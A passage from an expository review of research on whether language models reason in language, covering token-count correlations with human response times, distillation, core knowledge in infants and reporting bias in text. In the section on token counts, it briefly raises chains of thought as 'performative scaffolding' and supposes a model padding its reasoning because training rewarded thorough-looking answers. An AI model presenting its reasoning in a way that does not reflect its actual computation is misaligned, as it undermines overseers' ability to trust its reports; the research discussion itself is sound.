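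Under the condition about games, a system without language would count against Rothschild's view only if it did something that language models had not done. Rothschild says that no AI system could learn new games at a human rate when he was writing, but he still called language models general reasoners because they made sensible inferences on many subjects. A fairer condition would require only reasonable inferences in several domains, shown through actions or predictions instead of words.

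Many video systems cannot test Rothschild's view, because their training includes captions or other text. He can credit that language if such a system reasons well, and poor reasoning would not refute him either. When he lightly revised the chapter in May 2026, he added that world models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 would deserve discussion but would not significantly change his basic argument. Whether he is right depends on how well systems trained without natural language can reason. He also counts reasoning models as evidence for his view, which assumes that the words they write contribute to their reasoning.

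Tenenbaum thinks intelligence begins with the ability to model a changing world and choose actions in it, which mice have without language and which language later extends. He describes work by Lio Wong and others that uses a design the conditions do not cover. A language model translates sentences into probabilistic programs, which specify how likely different situations are, and a separate procedure uses the programs to calculate what follows. Such a system would not refute Rothschild, since it contains a language model, but it would carry out its inferences in the programs and use English only for input and output. So the claim that a general reasoner needs training on language could hold even if natural language is a poor medium for the reasoning itself.

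### From models to people

Rothschild is cautious about extending his conclusion to people. Language models have much less built-in structure than a human brain, lack people's non-linguistic abilities, and learn from vastly more language than anyone hears in a lifetime. He therefore calls their success a "possibility proof" that learning from language can transform what a system can do. It does not establish how much learning from language transforms a person. He accepts that people may not need language for any form of thought that researchers have tested, but he claims that language makes some inferences much easier.

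Rothschild does reject a common reason for thinking that language could not help. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that speech has to be compressed because mouths are slow, whereas brain areas can exchange information over "thick cables" and do not need to compress it. Rothschild replies that this considers only the difficulty of moving information. Someone who has to draw a conclusion from a scene must also decide which of its details to use, and more bandwidth does not make that easier. This reply is fair, but it shows only that a thinker needs some abstract code, which might be one that the brain had before it acquired language.

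The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that people are born with a general language of thought, and that English or Chinese merely expresses what they think in it. He also denied that anyone could learn to reason in a natural language without first having such an inner language. Language models count against this claim, since they start with random weights and learn to reason from text. Rothschild adds that there is little evidence for a single inborn code as expressive as English. If people have no such code, natural language could make general reasoning possible instead, although he mentions other candidates, such as a general human ability to compress information into symbols.

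Lupyan makes the bolder claim, in *The Role of Language in Human and Machine Intelligence*, that exposure to language structures human minds in some of the same ways as it does language models. He is answering the objection that language models reveal what a machine can extract from text and nothing about people. His claim is plausible for exact numbers above three, but much less so for objects, agents and causes. Rothschild himself says that people largely learn to divide the world into these categories without language, since infants and animals do it too. A language model has to learn even these categories from text.

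## The view that models learn from text to reason in a non-linguistic form

Andrea Gregor de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko of MIT think that a language model learns to reason partly from text and writes text to keep track of its work, but that the computation that finds the answer probably uses non-linguistic representations. Similarly, a person can learn long division from a textbook and later do it without recalling any of the book's sentences.

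People who hold this view can therefore accept much of what Lupyan and Rothschild say about training data, but not that models reason in natural language. De Varda told MIT News that when reasoning models write out their steps, "It's as if they were talking to themselves," but he takes the errors and nonsense in those steps as a sign that the actual reasoning happens outside the words. If models reasoned in the words they write, nonsense in the steps should lead to wrong answers, and often it doesn't.

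This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A model may ignore a wrong step or correct it later, so its answer could still depend on the correct sentences. Even if the written words contributed nothing, the activations might be much like language, with a representation for each word and a grammatical structure connecting them. De Varda concludes that the reasoning is not linguistic, and not just that it happens outside the written words, partly by analogy with people, who do this kind of work largely outside the language network. The analogy is stronger if models resemble people in other ways when they reason, and he and Fedorenko have measured one possible resemblance.

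### Knowing a language and using it to think

The view developed from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), in which Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, Evelina Fedorenko, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues distinguished two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, for example that English has "the keys to the cabinet are", not "is". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done, which also takes logic, arithmetic, knowledge of the world, keeping track of the situation and some idea of what other people think. If a model continues "Seven friends shared 21 apples equally, so each got" with "four", the sentence is grammatical but the arithmetic is wrong.

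Mahowald and colleagues based the distinction between formal and functional competence on the brain, where the language network handles formal competence and other networks supply most of the rest. They judged that the models of the time had come close to mastering formal competence, but that their functional competence was patchy and often improved only with specialised training or outside software. They also suggested that a model that used language as people do might need separate mechanisms for the two, which investigators can look for inside a network.

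Fedorenko has since changed her mind about what neural networks can do, without withdrawing anything she had said about language and thought. She told MIT News that until recently she was among those who thought that neural networks able to reason were "a long ways off". Then reasoning models appeared and did much better at mathematical problems and at writing code. Her earlier position allowed for this improvement, since reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a kind of specialised training.

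Reinforcement learning complicates the view that models learn to reason from text, since a reasoning model also learns from the scores its answers receive. To find out how much text and reinforcement learning each contributed, one would have to compare a reasoning model with the same network before reinforcement learning.

### The same problems for people and models

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people's response times with models' token counts, on four kinds of reasoning in a preprint and on seven tasks in the published version. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which shows its full chain of thought. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, later reused six of the tasks, and Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*,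 reanalysed the data from three, including ARC. Their papers give the sizes:

| Task | What the solver has to do | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words | Calculate a result | 84 of each | 60 people |
| Syllogisms | Draw a conclusion from premises | 32 | 24 people |
| Formal logic | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
| Relational reasoning | Combine relations, such as "taller than" | 84 | 310 people |
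| Intuitive reasoning | Judge causes in short stories about objects and people | 144 | 58 people |
| ARC | Infer a rule from coloured grids | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

The human times for the last three came from datasets that other groups had collected.

Within each task, the researchers correlated the average human time for each problem with the model's token count. The mean correlation was 0.57, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one, so the two measures shared roughly a third of their variation. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89 for single tasks, although *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) quotes 0.27 for relational reasoning. The correlation across tasks, using each task's average time and average token count, was 0.97. The pattern held in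 five other open models, two from OpenAI, two from Alibaba and one from Z.ai.

The 0.97 correlation is easy to overrate because it rests on seven points, and averaging over dozens of problems removes most of the unpredictability of single problems. Averaging made a large difference in an experiment by Davidson, in which 1,854 people saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a policy against hate speech. Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs. For individual decisions, the models' token counts correlated with the time people took at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the same decisions by the kinds of offensive language in each pair, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93.

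The within-task figure is therefore the more informative one, and it is still remarkable, because nobody designed R1 to find the same problems hard as people do. Fedorenko points out that the people who build these models "don't care if they do it like humans", so long as the answers are right. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that R1 writes little on simple tasks and more on complex ones, though it sometimes overthinks easy questions. The comparison with people adds that the time people take on a problem predicts, to some extent, how much R1 will write on it.

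### Whether longer texts mean more computation

A token count measures thinking only if the model does something useful with the tokens. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues tested this in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026). On six of the tasks, they varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, between low, medium and high, and also removed its chain of thought. These changes made very little difference to accuracy on five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for sums of two-digit numbers as for sums of one-digit numbers, although people take longer over the two-digit sums.

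Vankov and colleagues think the correlation simply reflects the training data. Reasoning models learn from texts in which harder problems come with longer worked solutions, so they may write more when a problem looks hard, even if they don't need the extra length to solve it.

The experiment is evidence against using tokens to measure effort, but not against de Varda's view of where the computation happens. If gpt-oss-120b can solve most of these problems without writing any steps, the computation must happen in its activations. This applies only to problems easy enough to solve that way, and it doesn't establish the format of the activations.

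De Varda and colleagues replied that chains of thought are linked to accuracy and reflect several dimensions of a problem's complexity. According to Hu and Wang, De Varda's group granted that models write something even for 2 + 2, but said that models write more as problems get harder. Hu and Wang checked this with four contrasts in arithmetic: addition against subtraction, sums without carrying against sums with it, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. They ran each contrast in digits and in words, on gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, at three levels of effort. The models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. In the exception, the smaller model wrote answers of about the same length for one-digit and two-digit problems in words.

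The score overstates the evidence somewhat, because the three effort levels produced nearly the same token counts for arithmetic and so are hardly independent tests. But even 15 out of 16 would be hard to put down to chance. Hu and Wang also found that carrying, as in 27 + 38 but not 21 + 34, reliably slowed people when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and that gpt-oss-120b's token counts followed the same pattern. A habit of writing more about problems that look hard could explain this only if the habit were sensitive to whether a sum involves a carry, and it would then start to look like a response to real difficulty. Vankov and colleagues saw no effect of an extra digit in the same model, but they looked at only 12 problems.

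Hu and Wang mainly tested whether the match with people changes when a model has more or less room to think, and found that it did not. The average correlation within tasks was almost the same at low, medium and high effort, and the correlation across the six tasks was about 0.89 at all three. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort, and that the effort setting only limits the length.

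However, Hu and Wang had said that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting did not change how much the models wrote. It made almost no difference to length for arithmetic and only a modest difference for the other tasks. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, because the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if effort did not matter as if it did. So the study shows that this setting is weak, but it is still unknown whether the match would survive a drastic cut in the number of tokens.

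Models trained by copying provide better evidence against the copying explanation. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models. Some, the teachers, had gone through reinforcement learning, while others, the students, had only learned to reproduce the chains of thought that such models write, a procedure called distillation. The correlation between token counts and the time humans took was 0.64 in the teachers and 0.34 in the students, lower than before distillation. The students had mostly learned to write about 2.4 times as much, regardless of the problem.

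The match seems to depend on a model having learned by trial and error how much writing a problem needs. If it came from imitating long solutions to hard problems, these students should have shown it best, and they did not. The result also supports one of the critics' worries, because the students' chains of thought look like reasoning but their length is a poor guide to how hard a problem is.

Yueqing Hu, who led both of these studies, also wrote a letter to the journal about the original paper, warning that chains of thought may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce what comes next without recording the computation behind it. De Varda and colleagues answered that a chain of thought need not be faithful for its length to track human effort. Similarly, the number of pages in a mathematician's rough notes gives an idea of how long the problem took, even if the notes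 are illegible. Their answer holds unless the model pads its chain of thought for some other reason, for instance because training rewarded answers that look thorough, in which case length would no longer measure the work.

### Problems that do not look hard

The wording of some problems indicates how hard they are. A syllogism with "some" and "not" in its premises is usually harder than one with "all" throughout, so a model could learn to write more whenever those words appear. Arthur therefore turned to abduction, choosing the best explanation for facts that do not determine which explanation is correct.

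Each of 160 problems gave the beginning and end of a very short story and two candidates for what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends, "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The candidates are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation because it would need covering up. The two options never differed in length by more than one word, and a reader can't tell from their form how hard the choice is.

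Arthur gave the problems to 120 people and eight models. Problem length correlated with people's times at 0.67 because longer texts take longer to read, so Arthur removed its influence from both the times and the token counts. (Reading time might also explain part of the original match across tasks, since a short story takes longer to read than a sum.) With length removed, times and token counts still correlated positively for every model, at 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models. The highest correlation was for gpt-oss-120b, but even its token counts accounted for only about 35% of the variation in human times that was not measurement noise.

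These correlations may be a little too low. Arthur first had the models pick the most probable token at every step, which produces only one answer per problem and sometimes makes a model repeat itself. When Arthur added some randomness and averaged over 25 runs, the correlation for gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.41 to 0.55. For R1, averaged over ten runs, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. De Varda and colleagues' within-task figures may therefore be too low as well.

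Models and people also made similar mistakes. People chose correctly on 82.5% of the problems that R1 got right and on 47.8% of those it got wrong, slightly worse than guessing. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning rather than recalling stored answers. It is some evidence, but a badly written story with a doubtful official answer would mislead both people and models, and the source of these stories deliberately kept the pairs hardest to tell apart.

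The comparison between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is the most interesting one for the question of what text teaches. Both were built from the same base network, but V3 is not a reasoning model, although Arthur asked it to think step by step. Its correlation with human times was 0.20, against 0.33 for R1. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), so the experiment does not establish whether R1's training as a reasoning model improved the match. Arthur's test treated the two correlations as though they came from separate groups of volunteers, but both used the same human times, and a test designed for such data would have been more sensitive.

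V3's output also shows some sensitivity to how hard people find a problem, even though V3 did not have the training that turned its base network into R1. This is some evidence that the sensitivity comes from learning to predict text, though V3 too had some further training after that. On ARC, Han-yu Wang found no correlation between the length of V3's answers and the time people took, and weak but reliable correlations, from 0.16 to 0.30, for the reasoning models. However, V3 solved only 18 of those puzzles, and the length of its answers may not mean much when it almost always fails. Together with the distillation results, these comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the match between models and people, but not that it creates the match from nothing.

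### Giving up and carrying on

Two solvers can find the same problems hard and still respond to the difficulty differently. In most of the studies above, solvers take longer on harder problems and also fail at them more often, so a long chain of thought might be necessary for success or might be a sign that the solver is failing. Wang distinguished these possibilities by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

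On ARC, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed chains of thought were about 26% longer than their successful ones. People who failed had often given up early, though others worked hard without success. The typical person made 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed chains of thought contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful ones of the same length.

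Intuitive reasoning showed the same tendencies, though the tendency in humans was too weak to be certain. In relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately. A joint analysis again found a difference between people and models, but each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so the evidence is weak. The data also contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so they compare models that solved a puzzle with others that did not. Nobody has yet shown that the same model writes more when it fails a given puzzle than when it solves it.

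To explain the difference, Wang uses a standard account of when thinking is worthwhile. Let *V* be the value of the best answer a solver has so far, and κ the cost of one more step. Taking the step makes sense as long as

E[*V*(after the step) − *V*(now)] > κ,

where E stands for the solver's expectation. A volunteer who sees no way forward expects little improvement, has other things to do, and stops. A model might carry on because it wrongly expects the next step to help. It might also carry on because the step costs it nothing. If training rewards only the final answer, then κ is close to zero, and there is no reason to stop while any chance of success remains.

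The contrast matters for the original finding because ARC took people the most time and models the most tokens. R1 solved only 61 of the 298 ARC puzzles for which its answer could be scored, and the other reasoning models with enough scorable answers did no better. Much of what they wrote on ARC was therefore unsuccessful search, and attempts that a person might have abandoned account for a good deal of their high token counts there.

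### What a match in difficulty can show

In *No deep insights into the alignment between human and deep learning reasoning processes* (2026), Marin Dujmović objected that two systems may behave alike for different reasons, and used the example of a bird and a car. Both take longer to travel farther, but a bird flaps its wings and a car burns petrol. De Varda and colleagues accepted the general point. According to Hu and Wang, they replied that the match holds at the rational level, which concerns what a problem demands and how a solver should spend its effort, and not at the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps the solver takes.

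That reply claims about as much as the evidence supports, and it is not trivial. A pocket calculator takes practically the same time to add 21 + 34 as 27 + 38, and a system that looked up stored answers would not need longer for a sum with a carry. Reasoning models, by contrast, use more computation when a sum involves a third number and, at least for the larger of the two models that Hu and Wang tested, when it involves a carry. This suggests that they work through a problem part by part, as people do, probably because the problem itself has those parts.

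A match in difficulty would be expected whether models reasoned in an abstract code or in English, so it does not show which format the computation takes. Carrying makes extra work for someone who adds by reciting "seven and eight make fifteen, carry the one", and also for someone who adds silently on an abacus. Both would take longer on sums that require it, although only the first uses words.

De Varda and colleagues took their results as a challenge to the idea that human-like thinking requires an architecture built to manipulate symbols. Vankov and colleagues object that the models' success cannot show that symbols are unnecessary, because researchers disagree about whether reasoning models have learned to manipulate symbols internally. Similarly, as long as nobody knows what form a model's internal computation takes, the amount of computation cannot show that the form is non-linguistic.

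The match is also a poor guide to format because it appears in such different tasks. It appears in arithmetic, which people do without the language network, and in Davidson's experiment, which depends on what words mean and how offensive they are. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more. Davidson also mentions that language models' word probabilities help to predict how long people take to read a text. If the match appears whether or not people rely on language, it cannot show whether a model does.

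A more telling experiment would use problems whose difficulty depends on the format. The French for 97, *quatre-vingt-dix-sept*, translates as "four-twenty-ten-seven", while the Italian *novantasette* translates as "ninety-seven". Researchers could give a model the same sums in digits, with instructions in French or Italian, and have it answer without writing any steps. If the model worked with the names of the numbers, it should do worse on sums in the nineties in French. If it worked with quantities or digits, the language should make no difference. Researchers can also intervene more directly by disabling parts of the network or replacing the written steps with strings of dots. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that such dots can sometimes serve the same purpose as readable text.

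De Varda and Fedorenko consider the question open. They still ask whether models represent information as the brain does, and how those representations lead to solutions. They also ask whether models will be able to solve problems that require knowledge of the world that their training texts never state explicitly.

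## The view that text leaves out the foundations of human knowledge

Long before they can talk, infants expect a shoe that disappears behind a curtain to still be there, and adults hardly ever write this down. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke traces such expectations to core knowledge, which she thinks is inborn and guides children's later learning. If people build the rest of their knowledge on this core, and text contains too little information for a network to learn it, then language models have learned algebra and law without the foundations that people have.

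### Six systems that come before speech

Spelke describes six systems, which represent objects, places, number, the forms of things (by which people recognise a tree), agents (who act to reach goals) and social beings (who share experiences). The list may not be final, since *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) describes four systems and a possible fifth. Each system works automatically and unconsciously, as vision does, but represents properties that nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched or the goal behind a movement.

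Infants cannot answer questions, so experimenters usually measure how long they look. Infants gradually lose interest in an event that repeats, and they look longer when something changes or surprises them. In one of Spelke's experiments, four-month-olds watched a rod with a block hiding its middle. The experimenters then took the block away and showed either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap between them. Infants who had seen the two ends move back and forth together looked longer at the pieces, so they had assumed the ends belonged to one object. Infants who had seen the rod standing still looked at both displays for equally long.

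Newly hatched chicks also perceive partly hidden objects as whole, and so do newborn babies when the object is a rod that moves in rapid jumps. Some of these abilities appear before the animal or infant has seen anything, so they cannot come from language and can owe little to learning by sight.

Infants seem to understand something about agents nearly as early. Three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier and make an object light up. After the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the hand still took the detour, as though they expected it to go straight to its goal. The clearest evidence about knowledge of places comes from animals. A disoriented rat looks for food by the shape of the room and ignores a white wall that it could use to identify the correct corner. Toddlers of 18 months behave the same way.

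Some psychologists think looking times provide too little evidence to draw conclusions about what infants know. Spelke answers that experiments on reaching, recordings of brain activity and studies of animals support the same conclusions. Her answer is convincing for objects, places and number, but weaker for social beings, because very young infants' social behaviour is subtle and, as she says herself, hard to interpret.

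### How the systems fail

Psychologists identify a core system partly by its signature limits, which are patterns of success and failure that recur across tasks, ages, species and cultures. Two of these patterns concern quantity.

*Crossing the Boundary*, a paper on infants' memory for speech, describes an experiment in which infants of 10 to 12 months watch crackers go into two containers and can then crawl to either one. They reliably choose the fuller container when the choice is between one cracker and two, or one and three. They choose at random between two and four, three and six, and even one and four, although one and four are easier to tell apart by ratio than one and two. Apparently, the infants can track about three objects at once, and when a container holds more than that, they lose track of the whole set instead of remembering it as "quite a few".

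Adults can follow only three or four separately moving objects. The Pirahã, an isolated people in the Amazon whose language has very few number words, show the same limit. But according to *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities*, six-month-olds can manage only one object, and infants reach three or four by their first birthday. This growth fits poorly with Spelke's claim that core knowledge has the same limits in infants as in adults, unless it is growth in the infants' memory and not in the core system.

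Larger numbers produce a different pattern. *Testing the role of symbols in preschool numeracy* describes six-month-olds who looked at pictures of 8 objects until they lost interest. A picture of 16 objects revived their interest, but a picture of 12 did not. Kinzler and Spelke explain such results by saying that the imprecision of a represented number grows in proportion to the number. Suppose the brain represents *n* objects as a bell curve centred on *n*, with a spread of *wn*. How easily an infant can tell *a* from *b* then depends on the difference between them compared with their combined spread:

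*d* = |*a* − *b*| / (*w*√(*a*² + *b*²))

For 8 against 16, *d* is 0.45/*w*, and for 8 against 12 it is 0.28/*w*. For 16 against 32 it is again 0.45/*w*, although the difference is twice as large, because only the ratio matters. The value of *w* falls with age. Newborns can match 4 or 12 syllables to a picture with the same number of objects, but they fail when the numbers are 4 and 8, which six-month-olds can tell apart.

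For sets of up to three, ratio makes no difference. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* reports that infants distinguish 2 from 3 as accurately as 1 from 3. The contrast with larger sets suggests two systems, one that follows individual objects and one that estimates the size of a group. Adults still have both after decades of using exact numbers. When they look at arrays of dots, their brain responses grow as the number rises from 1 to 3 but not from 8 to 24.

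### What language adds

Spelke thinks language plays a large part in the next stage of development. In one experiment, ten-month-olds saw a toy duck and a shoe come out from behind a screen one at a time. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different, but they did not use the difference to work out how many objects there were. In later experiments, when someone said "Look, a truck. Look, a duck," infants expected two objects.

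Spelke's explanation is that the core systems compete for attention, so young infants cannot easily combine what one represents with what another does. Words are compact and can form phrases, so children can use them to combine these representations. She also thinks that a language guides children to useful concepts, because the words for those concepts tend to be short and frequent. This resembles Lupyan's argument about inherited vocabulary. But in Spelke's account, a child who learns the phrase "two ducks" already represents objects and quantities, and the words connect these representations. A model trained only on text has to learn both the representations and the connections between them from words.

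It is less certain that language combines the systems than that the systems exist. In a commentary on Spelke's précis, Tauzin, Jacob and Gergely point to an experiment in which ten-month-olds saw a hand bring out two unfamiliar objects in turn and show that each did something different. Nobody named either one, but the infants expected to find two objects if someone had first spoken to them in the voice adults use with babies. So infants may need a sign that someone is communicating with them, and not necessarily a word for each object. Spelke leans towards language as the cause but calls the question open.

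### Hard skills without simple ones

In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) apply Spelke's theory about people and animals to language models. They observe that people build hard skills on simple ones. A young child may think that a row of coins contains more coins after someone spreads it out. Once the child understands that rearranging things does not change their number, they can use that understanding to learn arithmetic. A language model is trained on nursery rhymes and university algebra in the same corpus, and nothing ensures that it learns what a quantity is before it learns to manipulate equations.

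Luo and colleagues use this difference to explain two odd features of language models. One is that models fail at tasks that small children find easy but succeed at tasks that few adults can do. This is a case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. The other is brittleness, meaning that a model may solve a problem and then fail when someone changes an unimportant detail. A model that doesn't understand quantities has to rely on how the problem looks, so it can't see that the changed problem is the same one, as a person who understands quantities can.

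The argument is attractive because one missing ingredient would account for both. Research on children gives it some support. Spelke reports that games connecting pictures of sets and shapes to number words and symbols help children's mathematics more, and for longer, than games with words and symbols alone. But preschool activities that exercise only the sense of approximate number have had no lasting effect on mathematics at school. Children seem to benefit from having the foundation and the symbols together, but it doesn't follow that a network must learn in the same way.

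Luo and colleagues admit that their explanation depends on this assumption. A machine might reach robust reasoning by another route. The theorems that models proved in 2026 show that they can develop hard skills to a very high level, whether or not they have the simple ones. The evidence that they lack the simple ones comes mainly from models of the GPT-4o generation that had learned from images as well as text, so those failures cannot show that learning from text alone was the cause.

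Models are also brittle on some tasks that don't involve anything infants know. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in bare logical symbols, with no objects, places or people in them. The models often wrote an invalid step that they rejected when shown it on its own. They could evidently recognise the error but could not reliably use that knowledge in the middle of a proof. A better grasp of solid objects would probably not have helped.

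Luo and colleagues consider that models may have core knowledge but be unable to access it, because training has scattered it across too many weights. They also allow that a model might learn core knowledge by manipulating symbols. Both concessions are reasonable, but they weaken the case against text. If the knowledge is in the network and the network fails to use it, the corpus contained enough to learn it from. As a remedy, they propose training models on simulated versions of experiments from developmental psychology, and they see no obstacle in the architecture.

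### What nobody bothers to say

The argument about missing foundations needs a reason why text should be short of core knowledge in the first place. People's habits of communication provide one. As *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains, speakers take for granted what their listeners already know and discuss unusual events at length. The phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe", an example that Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) give in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. Roughly,

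frequency in text = frequency in the world × chance that someone writes about it.

A network trained to predict text learns how often events are mentioned. If it treats that as how often they happen, it will rank murder as more common than breathing. A larger corpus does not help by itself, since it only gives a better estimate of how often events are mentioned.

Kamath and colleagues examined this problem in image captions. They estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions in a collection of some two billion express a spatial relation such as "left of". Someone who photographs two pets writes "a cat and a dog", because saying which one is on the left would suggest that it mattered. Models trained on such captions did badly at spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events, and larger models and more data did not solve the problem. But captions are an extreme case, because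 their writers can leave out what the picture shows. People who write novels or assembly instructions often have to say where things are.

Core knowledge should appear in writing even less often than facts such as the position of a cat. People don't need to mention it because everyone has it, and they can't easily describe it because it is unconscious. Spelke argued in her book that language never expresses core knowledge. She has since become less sure, because of experiments by Lin and Dillon in which people saw two connected line segments. People who were told that the segments were part of an object joined them up, while people who were told that they were part of a path continued the pattern. Ordinary words can therefore activate core knowledge, even if they do not state it.

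### Whether text is enough after all

A fact that nobody states can still affect what people write. Suppose a character in a novel puts her keys in a drawer and opens the drawer forty pages later. The author will not mention that the keys went on existing in between. But a network that has kept track of them will give a higher probability to "keys" when the character reaches in, so training rewards it for tracking them. Text also hardly ever presents impossible events as ordinary occurrences, and their absence helps a model learn that they are improbable.

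These traces are enough for a model to learn some facts about perception. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that text-only models arrange colour words much as people arrange the colours they see. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that very large models overcame some of the errors about typical colours that smaller models had exaggerated. So text is a distorted record of the world, as the reporting argument holds, but a good enough learner can correct some of the distortion. How much probably depends on the subject, since millions of stories depend on hidden things staying where they are and very few on the exact angle at which a pile of plates begins to slide.

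Another reply is that core knowledge may not need a special inborn system. Fränken, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, gave a general-purpose learner ten images from each of eight miniature worlds. An image-compression network, which they had trained beforehand, turned the images into grids of codes. The learner then searched for a short program *H* that explained the sequence of images *D*, using Bayes' rule:

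P(*H* | *D*) ∝ P(*H*) P(*D* | *H*)

A program scores well if it is simple (high P(*H*)) and predicts the images accurately (high P(*D* | *H*)). For a block sliding to the right, the learner found a program that moves the block by a fixed distance at each step. When the block passed behind a screen, the same program fitted best if the block kept moving behind it, so the learner filled in the hidden block. It also counted two blocks as one object if one rule of movement covered both, and as two if one moved while the other stayed still.

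This shows that a learner can discover from very little data that objects persist. However, Fränken and colleagues had supplied the operations from which the learner built its programs, including one that moves a pattern to a new position without changing it, which is already close to the idea of a rigid object. The learner also saw images, and the experiment does not show that it could have learned the same thing from sentences. The experiment also does not explain how chicks can have such knowledge before they have seen anything. It makes it more plausible that a network could learn core knowledge from suitable data, but leaves open whether text is suitable.

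Philosophers have long debated the more general objection that no one can think without having had senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) rejects it. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses or mental images. It could still judge that one plus one is two, prove that there are infinitely many primes, and wonder what causes its thoughts. Chalmers finds nothing incoherent in this, and no discovery about human thought that would rule it out. If the thinker could also exchange text with others, it could think about Barack Obama, because a chain of speakers would link the name back to him.

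A thinker without senses could not fully grasp what red or pain is, or what it is to dance. Chalmers is inclined to add space, since such a thinker might understand the mathematics of space but not space as people experience it. This matters because places and forms are spatial. He argues that a thinker without senses is possible, but he does not claim that language models think. Such a thinker could be possible even if training on text never produced one.

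Chalmers's reply does not defeat the argument about core knowledge, because that argument is not really about the senses. If Spelke is right, infants bring core knowledge to what they see, so a camera alone would not give it to a model. Another of Chalmers's points is more relevant. He expects that if someone wrote out everything a set of images contained, a powerful text-only model would answer written questions about as well as one that had received the images. If so, what a model can learn depends on the information in its data, not on whether the data are words or pictures, and the important question is how much people leave out when they write.

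### Three things a test might show

The claim that a model has core knowledge could mean that it can state the facts, that it predicts correctly in new cases, or that its representations have the signature limits. Each needs a different test:

| Claim | Example with number | Example with objects |
|---|---|---|
| The model can state the facts | It answers that 16 is more than 8 | It answers that hidden objects still exist |
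| It predicts correctly in new cases | It picks the larger of two groups it has never met | It works out where an object ends up in a new story |
| Its representations have the signature limits | It confuses 8 with 12 more often than 8 with 16 | It copes with three objects and suddenly fails with four |

A model's ability to state a fact is weak evidence that it can use that fact, because the corpus contains psychology textbooks that describe what infants know. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to apply it. People can also use knowledge that they don't report. Disoriented adults in a bare rectangular room search for a hidden object only in the corners that fit the room's shape, yet many of them say that they simply guessed.

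Correct prediction is better evidence if the cases are new. A model may have read about the duck and the shoe, so an experimenter has to change the objects, the layout and the wording. But a system can pass such a test without having the signature limits. A program that counts dots is as accurate comparing 8 dots with 12 as comparing 8 with 16, and a program that keeps a list of objects and their positions can follow a hundred of them. The limits come from how people's brains store quantities and objects, not from the tasks. A transformer can attend to every object mentioned earlier in a story, so there is no obvious reason for it to fail at the fourth object.

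Even in people, it is unclear how much we can learn about core knowledge itself from the limits. Spelke says that nobody knows whether the number system is imprecise or whether the imprecision comes from the perception and memory that work with it. If it comes from memory, a model could represent number the way an infant does without making an infant's mistakes.

Conversely, a model could show one of the limits for a different reason. Any system whose errors grow in proportion to the number will confuse 8 with 12 more often than 8 with 16, and a model might also learn the pattern from people's estimates in its training text. The evidence would be much stronger if a model's accuracy depended on ratio for large groups but not for groups of up to three, and if it also abruptly lost track of objects when there were more than three.

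Prediction in new cases is the most important of these tests for deciding whether text leaves out something that reasoning needs. A text-only model that reliably predicted what objects and agents do would have the knowledge that Luo and colleagues think is missing, and they would need another explanation for its brittleness. If the model had none of the signature limits, that would show only that it represents the world differently from an infant.

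## Whether the reasoning takes place in the written words

Rothschild and de Varda disagree about how much of a model's reasoning happens in the words it writes. The model reasons in these words if it draws its conclusion from what the sentences mean, as a reader does with an argument. The text could also be just a memory, where later passes through the network look up earlier results. Or it could be a by-product that the model has learned to write but does not use to reach its answer.

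### What writing adds to a transformer

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the second, and someone swaps them two at a time. A model can follow the ball by writing down its position after each swap:

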